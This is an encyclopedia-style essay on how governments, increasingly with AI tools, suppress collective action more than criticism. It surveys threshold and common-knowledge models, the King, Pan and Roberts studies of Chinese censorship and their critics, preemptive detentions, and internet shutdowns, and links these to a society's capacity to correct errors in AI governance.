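# AI-enabled suppression of coordination and society's ability to correct course

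## How people come to act together, and how rulers prevent it

AI-enabled suppression of coordination is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly by governments, to stop people from organising. Software can scan millions of messages a day, match faces in a crowd against a database, or rank people by how likely they seem to join a march. Police and censors did versions of this by hand for centuries, but AI may let a state prevent protest earlier, for longer and at lower cost than it could with clerks and informers. This also matters for AI policy, because most plans for keeping AI safe assume that people who notice a mistake can tell others and get it corrected.

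Criticism is speech that finds fault with a government, leader, policy or company, whether or not it leads to action. Coordination is people aligning their actions because each expects enough others to do the same. Collective action is several people pursuing a goal together without the government directing them, as in a protest or strike. A million people can share a grievance, and even complain about it openly, but not protest because none of them knows whether the others would join. Studies of Chinese censorship showed that the distinction between criticism and collective action matters in practice, finding that censors removed posts tied to organised action far more often than posts that criticised the government.

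People who all want a regime gone may still fail to act, and *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001), a book that applies game theory to public ceremonies, separates two reasons. The first is free riding, where each person would rather somebody else took the risk. Free riders prefer to stay out whatever the others do, so only penalties or rewards will bring them in. The second is a coordination problem, where each person wants to take part if enough others do, so only their expectations have to change. Real protests probably involve some of both. But even a scheme to punish free riders depends on people joining in the punishing, which Chwe points out is usually a coordination problem too. To the extent that expectations are the obstacle, a ruler can keep discontented people from acting by keeping each of them unsure whether the others will.

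### Thresholds and the size of a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold: the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. The chance of arrest falls as a crowd grows, so someone who would never join eight people may join eighty. A threshold therefore doesn't measure conviction. A committed person with a job to lose may have a higher threshold than a reckless person with mild opinions. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

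Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people milling around in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still gets broken, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, and an opinion poll would not distinguish them. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

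The general rule takes one line. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when it reaches a size r at which F(r) = r. Granovetter worked this out for 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly, almost nobody riots. As they spread out, the final number creeps up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The average person in the square is no angrier than before.

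Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a whole city has the evenly spread thresholds of the first example, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of those crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 percent will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, so roughly half will never have more than one rioter. Friendship matters too. A man who will join once half the crowd has joined sees 48 rioters out of 100 and holds back. But if 15 of his 20 friends there are among the rioters, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, his count becomes 63 out of 120, which is more than half, so he joins.

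Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the threshold model and let people behave a little randomly. This made the outcome less sensitive to small gaps in the thresholds, presumably because someone occasionally joins before their threshold is reached and fills the gap. The example of a crowd that collapses because of a single person therefore does not prove that one arrest can stop a revolution. There is stronger support for the conclusions that people with low thresholds matter far more than average opinion does, and that a population can want something badly and still not act.

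### What people know about one another

Granovetter assumed that people have complete information and can see how many others have joined, but they see much less under a government that punishes dissent. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) distinguished the preference a person would reveal in a secret ballot from the one they show in public, and called the gap preference falsification. Citizens who dislike a government hide their opinion as long as the opposition looks weak. Their silence makes the opposition look even weaker, so a regime that most people privately hate can seem secure to everyone, including its opponents.

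In his model a person weighs two things, the rewards of being seen on a given side and the discomfort of pretending. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how far somebody privately leans towards the opposition, and let S be the share of society, weighted by influence, that this person expects to back the opposition openly. The two choices are then worth

- f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) for siding with the government,
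- F(S) + N(x) for siding with the opposition,

where f and F stand for the benefits of having company on each side and N for the comfort of saying what one thinks. All three rise with the quantity in brackets. The political outcome itself appears nowhere, because one ordinary person has next to no influence on it. As S goes up, the first sum shrinks and the second grows, and a citizen who cheered the government last month may march against it this month without any change of mind. Each one who crosses over raises S for the next.

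Kuran proposed the model to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise nearly everybody at the time. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see a revolution in Russia.

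The fact that uprisings come as a surprise fits the theory but does not prove it. People may have changed their minds quickly, or observers may have been looking in the wrong place, and nobody can measure private preferences directly where voicing them is dangerous. If everyone faces the same rewards and risks, the model also predicts that the regime's strongest opponents will protest first, yet in Egypt in 2011 moderates began the protests and the Muslim Brotherhood initially held back. Sunstein's *Preference Falsification* (2025) applies the idea to the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, a range so wide that the idea might be too easy to fit to events after they happen. Still, it is well documented that people misjudge each other's views. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation while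 72 percent believed that most whites in their area did.

Even if every citizen learns privately that most others loathe the government, that may not be enough for them to act together, because each must also believe that the others have learned it. In Chwe's illustration, two co-workers stand at opposite ends of a packed bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink, and each would like to go, but only with the other. Both hear the shout, but if neither can tell whether the other heard it, both stay on the bus. Even if one sees the other look up, a similar problem remains, because the one who looked up may not know that anyone saw.

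They lack common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on without end. People don't have to reason through all those layers, because eye contact establishes them at once. A rally or a television broadcast known to have a large audience does the same, though less perfectly. Fifty people can all learn the same thing from an email sent by blind copy, but they can see who else received it only if they are copied openly.

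This is why, on Chwe's account, censors go after mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, which let people see that others have received the same message. It also explains an episode in Egypt. In 1977 President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, which had not changed for decades, and major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk without knowing how many others had noticed.

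News spreads faster through loose acquaintances, who reach into different circles, than among close friends, who mostly know one another. But each close friend can be fairly sure what the rest have heard. Chwe uses this to explain why studies often find that strong ties help people act together even though they are worse at spreading information.

### Agreeing that a ruler has gone too far

Citizens can have common knowledge of an event and still disagree about what it means. When a government arrests an editor or postpones an election, one citizen may see an abuse of power and another a sensible precaution. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose situations differ, and argues that they will struggle to solve it if each acts alone.

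*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) describes a society of one sovereign and two citizens, in which the sovereign can survive the anger of one citizen but not of both. He can therefore rob one and leave the other alone, perhaps with a share of the takings. The victim cannot win alone, and the other citizen has little reason to help. The sovereign will leave both alone only if he expects each to resist an injury to the other. For that, the citizens must recognise the same acts as injuries, and each must trust the other to return the help. A constitution can help by writing down in advance which acts count. Its limits last when they are what Weingast calls self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

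Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extended the argument to law in general. Ordinary people can punish an offender without police, by refusing to deal with them or by ruining their reputation, but this works only if people agree on what deserves punishment. Some institution has to set out that shared view, and in the paper's model it succeeds only if its rules have qualities such as stability, openness and clarity.

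The American election of 1800 is one of Weingast's cases. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, he writes that Madison and Jefferson both thought the Constitution had failed. It survived in part because enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson, their opponent, that their own party was using its powers illegitimately, and they voted out President John Adams. Voters doubtless had other reasons for leaving Adams, so the case illustrates the argument more than it tests it. It shows how hard it is to get people to call something an abuse when it does not hurt them. A ruler can keep them from doing so by targeting one group at a time, which requires little censorship.

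### What rulers ration, and the tools they use

A ruler could make organising nearly impossible by shutting down telephones, schools and roads, and would wreck the economy in doing so. Growth poses the same difficulty in slower motion. It brings in tax revenue and keeps people satisfied for a time, and it also produces cities, communications and educated citizens with the leisure for politics. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, asked how so many authoritarian governments had grown rich without losing power. Their answer was that these governments had learned to ration "coordination goods", the public goods that opponents badly need in order to organise but that matter relatively little for economic growth. They named four kinds:

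- political rights, such as free speech and the right to demonstrate
- more general human rights, including freedom from arbitrary arrest and the right to travel
- a free press
- accessible higher education

Roads, primary schools and clinics don't pose the same political risk to rulers. The authors argue that Fidel Castro risked nothing politically by improving health care in Cuba, and neither did Kim Jong Il by raising literacy in North Korea above 95 percent.

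To test the idea, they examined about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Allowing press freedom and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, while providing other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. Countries that suppressed coordination goods more heavily also had a longer lag between economic growth and democracy. These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a government that is already losing power may be unable to censor the newspapers. Higher education is the least convincing item on the list, because an advanced economy needs graduates. They also found that growth and suppression can coexist except at the highest levels of income per head. What an economy needs overlaps with what an opposition needs, so a good deal depends on how precisely a government can choose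 what to suppress. Removing one kind of message from a network that otherwise operates normally is much more precise than blocking a whole news service.

Governments use four tools to stop people from coordinating, and people often confuse them. Censorship removes or blocks messages, which limits what citizens know about one another. A Venezuelan law of December 2004, for example, allowed President Hugo Chávez to ban news reports of violent protests. Surveillance gathers information about who says what, who meets whom and who goes where. It controls people only when the police act on what they learn, or when people hold back because they know they are being watched.

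Deterrence means threatening or punishing some people so that others stay home out of fear. It raises a person's threshold, the number of others they want with them before they join. Deterrence depends on publicity, as when the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a prominent critic of President Vladimir Putin, in October 2003 and prosecuted him publicly. Surveillance can deter in the same way if it is visible enough. Chwe notes that in Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design with cells in a ring around a central guard tower, every prisoner could see that the others were being watched too.

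Preemptive repression is action against organisers or likely participants before a protest takes place, and it works even if nobody else sees it. In the first crowd in the square, with thresholds from 0 to 99, detaining the person whose threshold is 10 would stop the riot at ten people, and detaining the instigator would prevent it entirely. The police need to detain only a few people, but they have to know which ones, and people who hide their views from their neighbours also hide them from the police. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe with no appeal to the wider public.

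### Error correction and alignment governance

When people cannot speak or organise, the rest of society loses sight of problems along with its rulers. Error correction is a society's ability to notice a mistake, spread word of it, agree on a response and make those in power change course. If a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off payments to some claimants, somebody has to notice the mistake. The claimants have to tell one another, or each will take it for private bad luck. They then have to agree that the software is at fault, decide together what they want done about it, and act through a lawsuit, a campaign or a vote that the agency cannot ignore.

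A failure at any of these steps can leave the mistake in place. The Egyptians with the shrinking loaves noticed the problem but went no further. Many errors don't need a crowd to correct them, because an engineer or an official finds and fixes them. The four steps matter most when the people in charge don't know about the mistake or would rather not admit it. In those cases, free criticism may be enough for the first two steps, but the last two require coordination.

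AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Alignment governance is the set of rules, institutions and outside pressure meant to make AI developers and governments keep those systems safe and under legitimate control. It includes laws and regulators, as well as the journalists, employees, voters and protesters who press developers and regulators to act when they don't do so on their own.

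## Evidence that states suppress organising more than criticism

China is an unusually good place to test whether a government fears organising more than criticism. Its censors delete social media posts one by one, so a researcher who saves copies early enough can compare what disappears with what stays. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) compares two theories of what the censors target. Under state critique theory, they remove posts because they criticise the state, which leaves public discussion more favourable to the government. Under collective action potential theory, they remove posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whatever the posts say about the state.

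Earlier scholars had mostly not distinguished between the theory that states suppress criticism and the theory that they suppress organising. Censors would remove an angry post about a riot under either theory, so its removal doesn't show which is right. The theories differ only on posts that praise the government in connection with a protest and posts that attack the government but have nothing to do with a protest.

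| Kind of post | State critique theory | Collective action potential theory |
|---|---|---|
| About a protest, critical of the government | Censors remove it | Censors remove it |
| About a protest, supportive of the government | Censors leave it | Censors remove it |
| About a policy, critical of the government | Censors remove it | Censors leave it |
| About a policy, supportive of the government | Censors leave it | Censors leave it |

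### What disappeared in the first half of 2011

Chinese internet users faced three layers of censorship at the time. The Great Firewall blocked whole foreign sites such as Facebook. Keyword filters stopped posts that contained banned words, though writers got round them with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the word for "harmonious" in the official slogan "harmonious society". Human censors read posts after publication and deleted the ones they objected to. King and colleagues studied these human censors, whom clever wording does not fool.

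The researchers chose 85 topics in advance, including the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei, the one-child policy and an online video game. They automatically collected about 3.7 million posts on these topics from 1,382 websites, checked repeatedly whether each post was still online, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Deletions were easy to recognise because sites left a notice behind. Where the researchers tracked posts closely, most deletions came within 24 hours.

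Overall, censors removed about 13 percent of posts. The researchers' advance ratings of political sensitivity poorly predicted which posts they removed. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17 percent in the middle group and 16 percent in the least sensitive.

Events turned out to be a better guide. Online conversation about a topic ticks along until something happens, and then the volume jumps. The researchers found 87 such bursts, roughly the periods when volume ran more than three standard deviations above the topic's norm, and traced each one to an event. They sorted the events into five categories: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. An event went into the first category if it met any of three conditions:

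- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet
- it concerned people who had organised or incited such action before
- it touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest in the past

Two people who knew Chinese politics repeated the sorting independently and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes at the architect of the Great Firewall.

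The main measure, censorship magnitude, compares each topic with itself:

censorship magnitude = share of posts removed inside the burst − share removed outside all bursts

If censors normally delete 4 percent of posts on a topic but 31 percent during a burst, the magnitude is 27 percentage points. Subtracting the everyday rate adjusts for topics that attract more deletion all year round. The test is also fairly demanding, because censors have more posts to read during a burst and less time to read them.

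Bursts about events with collective action potential averaged 27 points. Those about government policy averaged −1 and those about other news −4, so censors were no stricter than usual during a burst of posts about, for example, a rise in power prices. The most heavily censored events included protests in Inner Mongolia, after a coal truck driver killed a herder, and riots by migrant workers in the southern city of Zengcheng. The collective action events with the lowest scores, such as a protest about ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*, seemed the least likely to bring people onto the streets.

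Some of the censored posts did not criticise the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt would protect people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors removed many posts about the rumour, much more often on local websites than on national ones. King and colleagues attribute this to crowds forming without officials having called for them. But a government might also delete a false rumour to end panic buying, so the case doesn't fully show why censors remove posts that criticise nobody.

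The case of Chen Fei is harder to explain as anything other than suppression of organising. Chen, an environmental campaigner in Wenzhou, backed a lottery to help local environmental protection. The central government supported him, but censors still removed all the posts in his favour on a local website. Chen had a record of organising. In the mid-2000s he had founded an environmental group with more than 400 registered members, which created China's first village without plastic bags and eventually prompted legislation.

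Examples like these could be unrepresentative, so the researchers also estimated how often censors removed critical and supportive posts across whole events. Software of the time was bad at judging the attitude of a single post, but much better at estimating what share of a large pile was critical. They ran it once on the deleted posts and once on the surviving ones, then turned the results round with Bayes' theorem:

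share of critical posts that censors deleted = dx / [dx + (1 − d)y]

Here d is the share of all posts that censors deleted, x is the share of deleted posts that were critical, and y is the share of surviving posts that were critical. Suppose censors delete 80 of 100 posts, and 40 percent of both the deleted and the surviving posts are critical. They have then deleted 32 of the 40 critical posts, or 80 percent, which is the same rate as for all posts. If the censors had singled out critics, critical posts would make up a larger share of the deleted posts than of the surviving ones.

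The researchers applied this to Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolian protests and a set of bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing. Censors had removed about 80 percent of the posts on these events, whether the posts criticised or supported the government. One deleted post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to protect people who lost their homes. Censors removed only about 10 percent of posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, with no real difference between critical and supportive posts. They left up a post that called the city government of Yulin shameless and greedy and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses.

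Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to this pattern. Censors deleted both at a high rate throughout the six months, whether or not there was a burst of posts. Since the second category is criticism, state critique theory explains some of the deletions even in these data.

The authors admit that their method misses posts that filters stopped before publication and posts that people were too afraid to write. They also did not study the arrest of bloggers or threats against them. They thought that violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship were probably the most important gaps, and that the government was likely to care most about the discussions they could not see. They describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains", but "individually free" can apply only to criticism that people still dared to post.

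How the study classified events also matters. It counted Ai Weiwei's arrest as a collective action event because he had mobilised people before, but he was also a famous critic, and posts about his arrest would almost inevitably touch on how the government treated critics. Pei (2011), in *Three Reasons for Beijing's Current Campaign Against Dissent*, attributed that spring's crackdown partly to fear of wider unrest and partly to political posturing before a change of leadership. The study therefore covers a tense period, when censors may have been quicker than usual to delete anything about crowds.

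### An experiment with 1,200 posts

Many Chinese sites ran new posts through an automated check and held suspicious ones until a person had looked at them. This was a serious problem for the 2013 study, because the researchers could not see the posts that the check stopped. If those posts were mainly criticism, the censors would have looked more tolerant than they were. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided the problem by writing the posts themselves.

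They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites. These included 97 of the country's top blogging sites, representing 87 percent of its blog posts, and the three leading microblogs, which resemble Twitter. In three rounds between April and July 2013, they picked events that people were already discussing and had native speakers write 1,200 original posts, some for the government and some against it. Eight of the events concerned policy or other government business, such as a rental tax and fines for driving through yellow lights. Four involved collective action:

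- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had burned herself to death in protest, which drew demonstrators
- a village uprising over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course
- an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment
- a clash between Uyghur protesters and police in Xinjiang that left 24 people dead

Each account submitted two posts. One account might support the government over a protest and criticise it over a tax, while another did the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned each account's pair of posts, their order and the events they covered. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post, at similar length and with the same keywords. Any difference in how often censors removed them should therefore come from what the posts were about, or from luck.

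Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Being for or against the government made no consistent difference. Six of the twelve event estimates showed more censorship of critics and six showed more censorship of supporters, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had only about a hundred posts on each protest, split evenly between critics and supporters, so they could easily have missed a ten-point bias against critics in any single case. A bias of that size across all twelve events would probably have shown up in the combined results.

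The automated check blocked many posts but explained almost none of the gap between protest posts and other posts. Of the 100 sites, 66 used it. It held 40 percent of the researchers' posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared, so this stage removed about a quarter of everything they submitted. The researchers estimated that any tendency of the check to hold protest posts more often added 0.3 of a percentage point to the gap, with a margin of error that included zero.

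This happened because the filters matched keywords, which don't reliably distinguish posts about protests from posts about policy. By comparing the held posts with the rest, the researchers worked out which words probably triggered the filters, including "masses", "government", "incident", "Xinjiang", "demonstration" and "corruption". They had also set up their own social media site in China, closed to the public, and a software provider's keyword list from April 2013 contained all the words they had identified that related to earlier events. A word like "corruption" appears both in complaints about crooked officials and in praise for a new law against bribery. Posts supporting the law used the word more than the complaints did, so the filters held more of them.

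Human censors corrected these mistakes. They read the held posts and decided which to publish, and they deleted unwanted posts that had gone straight online. The censors, rather than the software, separated posts about organising from the rest, which took a very large workforce. Government-run sites relied on the filters most. The researchers think this is because an employee there could lose their job at once for letting a protest post through, whereas private sites wanted traffic and preferred to publish first.

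The team also tested cases just outside the definition of collective action. Posts about a big democracy march in Hong Kong, which had no counterpart on the mainland, drew no clear extra censorship. Neither did posts about an online-only campaign in which people shared photographs of themselves with signs mocking a school principal under investigation for taking six pupils to a hotel. The censors seem to have cared about crowds that could gather on streets they were responsible for.

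To study criticism of the top leader, the researchers again observed real posts. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the visit to comment on house prices, poverty and the absence of elections. The researchers collected 82,280 posts before censors could remove them. Censors removed 18 percent of the posts that criticised Xi and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference within the margin of error. They removed posts that only described the visit at the highest rate, 21 percent.

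King and colleagues suggest that the leadership tolerates complaints because they help it identify and replace corrupt or incompetent local officials before public anger escalates. That is plausible, but the researchers did not observe leaders reading the complaints and acting on them in either study. They also could not tell whether anyone had set the rule that the censors appeared to follow, or whether it emerged from thousands of separate decisions. Other scholars dispute how much criticism the leadership tolerates.

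### Detaining people before an anniversary

Online censorship and arrests may be parts of the same effort. Police arrested Ai Weiwei on 3 April 2011, and King and colleagues found no sign in the news media that the arrest was coming. But by that day, censors were deleting more than twice the share of posts about him that the trend up to five days earlier predicted. The researchers also found unexpected shifts in censorship before two other surprise events, though they chose all three events in hindsight.

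*Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (Truex, 2019) examines detentions more systematically. A focal point is a time or place, such as a political anniversary, on which people can converge without arranging it. People who remember the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 know that others will be thinking of the killings on the same date, so the anniversary partly serves the coordinating role that Chwe attributed to rallies and broadcasts. Truex argues that governments anticipate these dates and detain people to get through them safely.

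Focal events alone appear to have accounted for more than 20 percent of the detentions of Chinese dissidents in the data between 1998 and 2014. These detentions tended to be shorter and to involve less formal criminal procedure, a pattern Truex calls "catch-and-release". Detentions in Tibet suggested that focal events differ between groups.

Short detentions around an anniversary make more sense as preemptive repression than as punishment for criticism. The police only need the likely organisers out of the way on the day when others might join them. A government that wanted to silence dissidents' criticism would have little reason to release them once the anniversary had passed, because they would be just as critical a month later. Most of the detentions do not fit this pattern, however, and many of those may well have punished speech.

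The detention records are sparse. The McConnell Center's *dr who china and unknown soldiers* (2016), an account of a talk by Truex, names their source as the Political Prisoner Database of the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The database held only a handful of reported cases for any given period, and the Chinese government discloses very little. If journalists and human rights groups watch more closely around anniversaries, they will record more of the detentions that happen then, which would exaggerate the effect.

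A further difficulty is that nobody can count the protests that police prevented. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) proposes an indirect approach. It distinguishes suppressing a protest that has begun, for example by beating or arresting protesters, from preventing one, for example by obstructing public spaces. In its model, prevention makes protest less predictable, presumably because police stop the protests they can foresee. The researchers have assembled a database of security alerts that includes advance warnings of protest. If protests seldom follow these warnings, prevention may be the reason.

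### Cutting the connection

Few governments can pay people to read everything their citizens post, and some cut off the internet instead. A shutdown blocks messages of every kind, so a government's reasons for ordering one are easier to infer from its timing than from what it blocks.

*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, including Roberts, 2023) compared 219 government-ordered shutdowns with 714 outages that had other causes, such as power failures, storms and severed cables. It covered 155 countries over four years and counted only complete disconnections on a national scale. The accidental outages make a useful comparison because the countries that suffer them are often economically and politically similar to those that order shutdowns. If bad infrastructure and political turmoil simply went together, both kinds of disruption would cluster on turbulent days.

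*First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, a research overview, reports that deliberate internet shutdowns were 9 times more likely to coincide with protests, 16 times more likely to coincide with elections and 286 times more likely to coincide with coups. Coups are rare, so the last figure is probably imprecise. Accidental outages were not significantly more likely on any of these days.

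The comparison depends on correctly identifying which outages were deliberate. The researchers drew partly on records from campaigners and the press, who are surely quicker to blame the government for an outage when there is a protest in the capital. A few accidents may therefore count as shutdowns. But the shutdowns tended to start exactly on the hour and to recur exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, which outages caused by storms don't do. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain such large differences.

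Campaigners use a broader definition, which includes blocking a single platform or deliberately slowing the network. On that basis Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. More than half were in Myanmar, India and Pakistan. The main triggers were as follows, with six shutdowns counted under both protests and elections:

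| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams, to prevent cheating | 11 | 6 |

Protest was therefore a common reason for shutdowns, but it accounted for only about a fifth of them. In Togo, one of the clearer cases, the authorities blocked Facebook, YouTube, Signal and Telegram after protests against a new constitution broke out on 26 June 2025. From 1 July to 5 September, they also slowed the internet every day from nine in the morning until midnight.

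Iran cut its internet connection nationwide on 8 January 2026, after unrest and protests in several cities. The blackout lasted until 18 January according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), or until 25 January according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026). The country had also restricted the internet during protests in 2019 and 2022. But its longest shutdown, which lasted 86 days from 1 March 2026, came during American and Israeli military operations. Monitors that track only route announcements miss such blackouts, because Iran's network operator keeps announcing its routes to the rest of the world while discarding traffic.

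Some governments cut off the internet before anyone has protested. Uganda did so on 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, and restored access after 101 hours. The Republic of Congo went offline for two days from the morning of 15 March, when the country voted on extending its president's rule. The Internet Society's *Are Congo and Uganda Election-related Internet Shutdowns a Sign of Things to Come?* (2026) counts this as the third election-related shutdown of the year, as many as in all of 2025. Rosson and Anthonio's figure for 2025 is four times as high, so the totals depend heavily on what people count. Many elections pass without a shutdown, even in countries that campaigners are watching. Access Now's *2025 elections and internet shutdowns watch* lists no detected shutdown for the votes in Gabon, Suriname, Burundi or Russia, but lists shutdowns in Cameroon and Tanzania.

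These blackouts are expensive. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* quotes an estimate that Iran's January shutdown cost 37.4 million dollars a day. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argued that clever autocrats ration what their opponents need and spare the economy. Disconnecting the whole country is less precise, and a government that does so presumably accepts the cost because it considers the moment dangerous.

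But governments may shut down the internet for reasons other than preventing people from organising. A shutdown also keeps footage of police violence from getting out, and Rosson and Anthonio linked 70 of the 2025 shutdowns to grave abuses such as murder and torture. On polling day, a shutdown slows reports of fraud. In these cases it silences witnesses and critics as well as organisers. Shutdowns are therefore good evidence that governments fear moments when people mobilise, but weak evidence that they object to organising more than to criticism.

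### How far the evidence extends beyond China

Only the two studies by King, Pan and Roberts directly compare how censors treat criticism and organising. They carried out both on Chinese social media between 2011 and 2013, before most of Xi Jinping's time in power. Truex's evidence about detentions also comes from China. A claim about what states in general suppress is therefore an extrapolation from China, which is an atypical state.

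China had enough censors to sort posts by hand, and its leaders may have found complaints about local officials especially useful in such a large bureaucracy. A poorer government might remove both criticism and calls to protest because it cannot tell them apart quickly enough. Elections could also lead a government to suppress more criticism. A ruler who has to win a reasonably honest vote has more to fear from it, because people who believe it can vote against the ruler without joining a crowd or knowing what anyone else will do. The cross-country results of Bueno de Mesquita and Downs do not settle whether states elsewhere suppress organising more than criticism, since the free press and free speech that they found dangerous to autocrats help critics as much as organisers.

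## Evidence that states suppress criticism too

Scholars who dispute the conclusions of King and colleagues mostly accept that Chinese censors watch for signs of crowds forming. They dispute the claim that, among posts unrelated to crowds, censors are no more likely to remove those that criticise the government. Some argue that the original research happened to sample unusually safe criticism. Others studied private chats, newsrooms or later years and found that critics fared worse.

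### Criticism that officials had asked for

Chinese officials sometimes publish a policy proposal and ask the public what is wrong with it. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) pointed out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with such consultations. Censors had an obvious reason to leave those complaints alone, but the study counted them together with unsolicited ones.

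Mixing the two can hide a real penalty for criticism. Let s be the share of critical posts that officials invited, a the rate at which censors remove invited criticism, and b the rate at which they remove the rest. The researcher then sees

removal rate for criticism = sa + (1 − s)b.

As a hypothetical example, suppose censors remove 10 percent of supportive posts, 4 percent of invited criticism and 16 percent of uninvited criticism. If half the criticism is invited, censors remove 10 percent of criticism overall, the same rate as for praise. An uninvited complaint would still be more likely to be removed than a post praising the government.

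Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the study's aggregate data, examined censorship directives, and concluded that the original thesis needed "a more conservative version", which seems fair. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that censors removed praise for the government when a protest was involved. It is also weaker against the 2014 experiment, in which the researchers wrote the posts themselves, unless officials were also inviting comments on the rental tax and the other policies. A government that leaves up the complaints it asked for is still tolerating criticism, though on subjects it has chosen.

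Criticism may also survive because a company chooses not to delete it. The Chinese government orders the censorship, but private firms do much of the deleting. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) used leaked documents from Sina Weibo, then the country's leading microblog, and found that the company disobeyed 16 percent of government directives. The company was worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. A surviving post that criticizes the government is therefore weak evidence that the government was willing to allow it.

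Disobedience of this kind protects calls to organise as well as complaints, so it doesn't by itself explain why the original studies found such a large gap between them. But Miller has also questioned the gap. *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* (Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2020) reports that Miller found Weibo censored collective action, political humour and criticism of the government at similar rates.

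### Complaints about services and challenges to the Party

When people complain about a polluted river, a one-party state can clean it up and become more popular, but it cannot meet a demand for free elections without risking its hold on power. Shao (2018), in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, calls the first kind of criticism a performance challenge and the second a political challenge, and argues that censors tolerate performance challenges because deleting them would look like a cover-up.

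Shao also noticed that three of the four real collective action events in the 2014 experiment severely challenged the Communist Party's rule. The Tibetan self-immolation and the clash in Xinjiang contradicted the Party's claims about its treatment of minorities, and Ai Weiwei stood for democracy. Only the village land protest was about low-ranking officials. Some of the censorship that King and colleagues attributed to collective action may therefore have been a response to the challenge to the Party. But that can't explain all of it, because posts about the land protest also disappeared much more often than posts about policy.

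To change one thing at a time, Shao invented events. Posting them online would have meant spreading rumours, so Shao described them to journalists and editors, who receive censors' instructions at work. Between January and May 2015, 59 of them rated 22 scenarios for political sensitivity. A score of 1 meant that anyone could report the event freely, and 7 meant that no newspaper would print it and no blog post about it would survive. Each scenario came in two or four nearly identical versions, and each person saw one of them at random. Shao gives these examples of how the strength of a challenge can vary:

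| Kind of challenge | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Political: who is corrupt | Director of a provincial department | Minister in the central government |
| Political: proposed cure for corruption | Stricter supervision by the Party | Free media and universal suffrage |
| Performance: harm from an accident | Five people injured | Thirty-five people injured |

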